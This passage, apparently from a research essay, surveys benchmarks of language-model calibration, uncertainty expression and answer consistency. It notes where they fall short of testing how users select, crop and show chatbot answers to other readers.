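Calibration benchmarks cover the part of the reader test that depends on how often answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A model that guessed among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

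Three other studies show how much the results depend on the task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry, then let it try. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models which portraits were AI-generated. Sánchez included a quiz on reading charts.

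| Task | Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | A frontier model | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |
| Portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 58.3% | +29.2 |
| Portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | +0.1 |
| Charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| Charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |

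The newest models in the portrait study were nearly calibrated, and most of the older ones were overconfident. The results on the conjectures show that a capable model can still be far from calibrated on very hard problems. Even so, when a conjecture the model went on to solve was paired with one it didn't, the model had been more confident about the solved one in 71% of pairs.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 difficult academic questions, lists calibration beside accuracy. The top entry is right 54.8% of the time with a calibration error of 39 points, while the second is right 46.5% of the time with an error of 20. This version of calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. None of these benchmarks lets a user choose among answers.

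Benchmarks of faithful uncertainty, such as *MetaFaith* by Liu and colleagues, come closest to the crop test because they compare how confident a model's wording is with how consistent its answers are. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same comparison and trains a model on answers hedged to match its confidence. These studies use ordinary, complete answers, but a tester could apply the comparison to selected, cropped answers with little change.

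*SelfReflect*, by Kirchhof and colleagues, checks whether a summary conveys the model's whole range of answers. It scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities in 94% of cases, while an ordinary judging model did so in 48%. Its choices agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 compared with 0.72, where 1 is perfect). But pasting 50 answers together would probably get the best score, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, and they wouldn't all fit in a screenshot.

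Consistency benchmarks provide much of what the search test needs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of web research and customer service tasks, and also tried five paraphrases. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes score 0.36. Consistency remained low for all the models and many were still sensitive to paraphrasing, although calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones. However, the score depends only on whether each attempt succeeded, while the tenant wants one particular answer, right or wrong.

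*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested 26 models by adding neutral material on the same topic to each question. Answers that changed less were more likely to be right. This helps with the control for wording, but a user who wants a yes may slant the question rather than add neutral material.

None of these benchmarks covers the reader test. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, people saw chatbot answers with signs of confidence, but the researchers chose the answers, and no sender had searched for one that suited them. None of this work tests the full sequence in which a user gets the answer they want, crops it, and shows it to a reader whose belief is then measured.

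A tester could start with the 60,000 answers that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues have released. They include about 50 draws per question from each service in each country, enough to estimate how often a shop could get an answer naming its own product first within ten tries. The tester could then show those answers to readers, with and without a count of how often the product came first.
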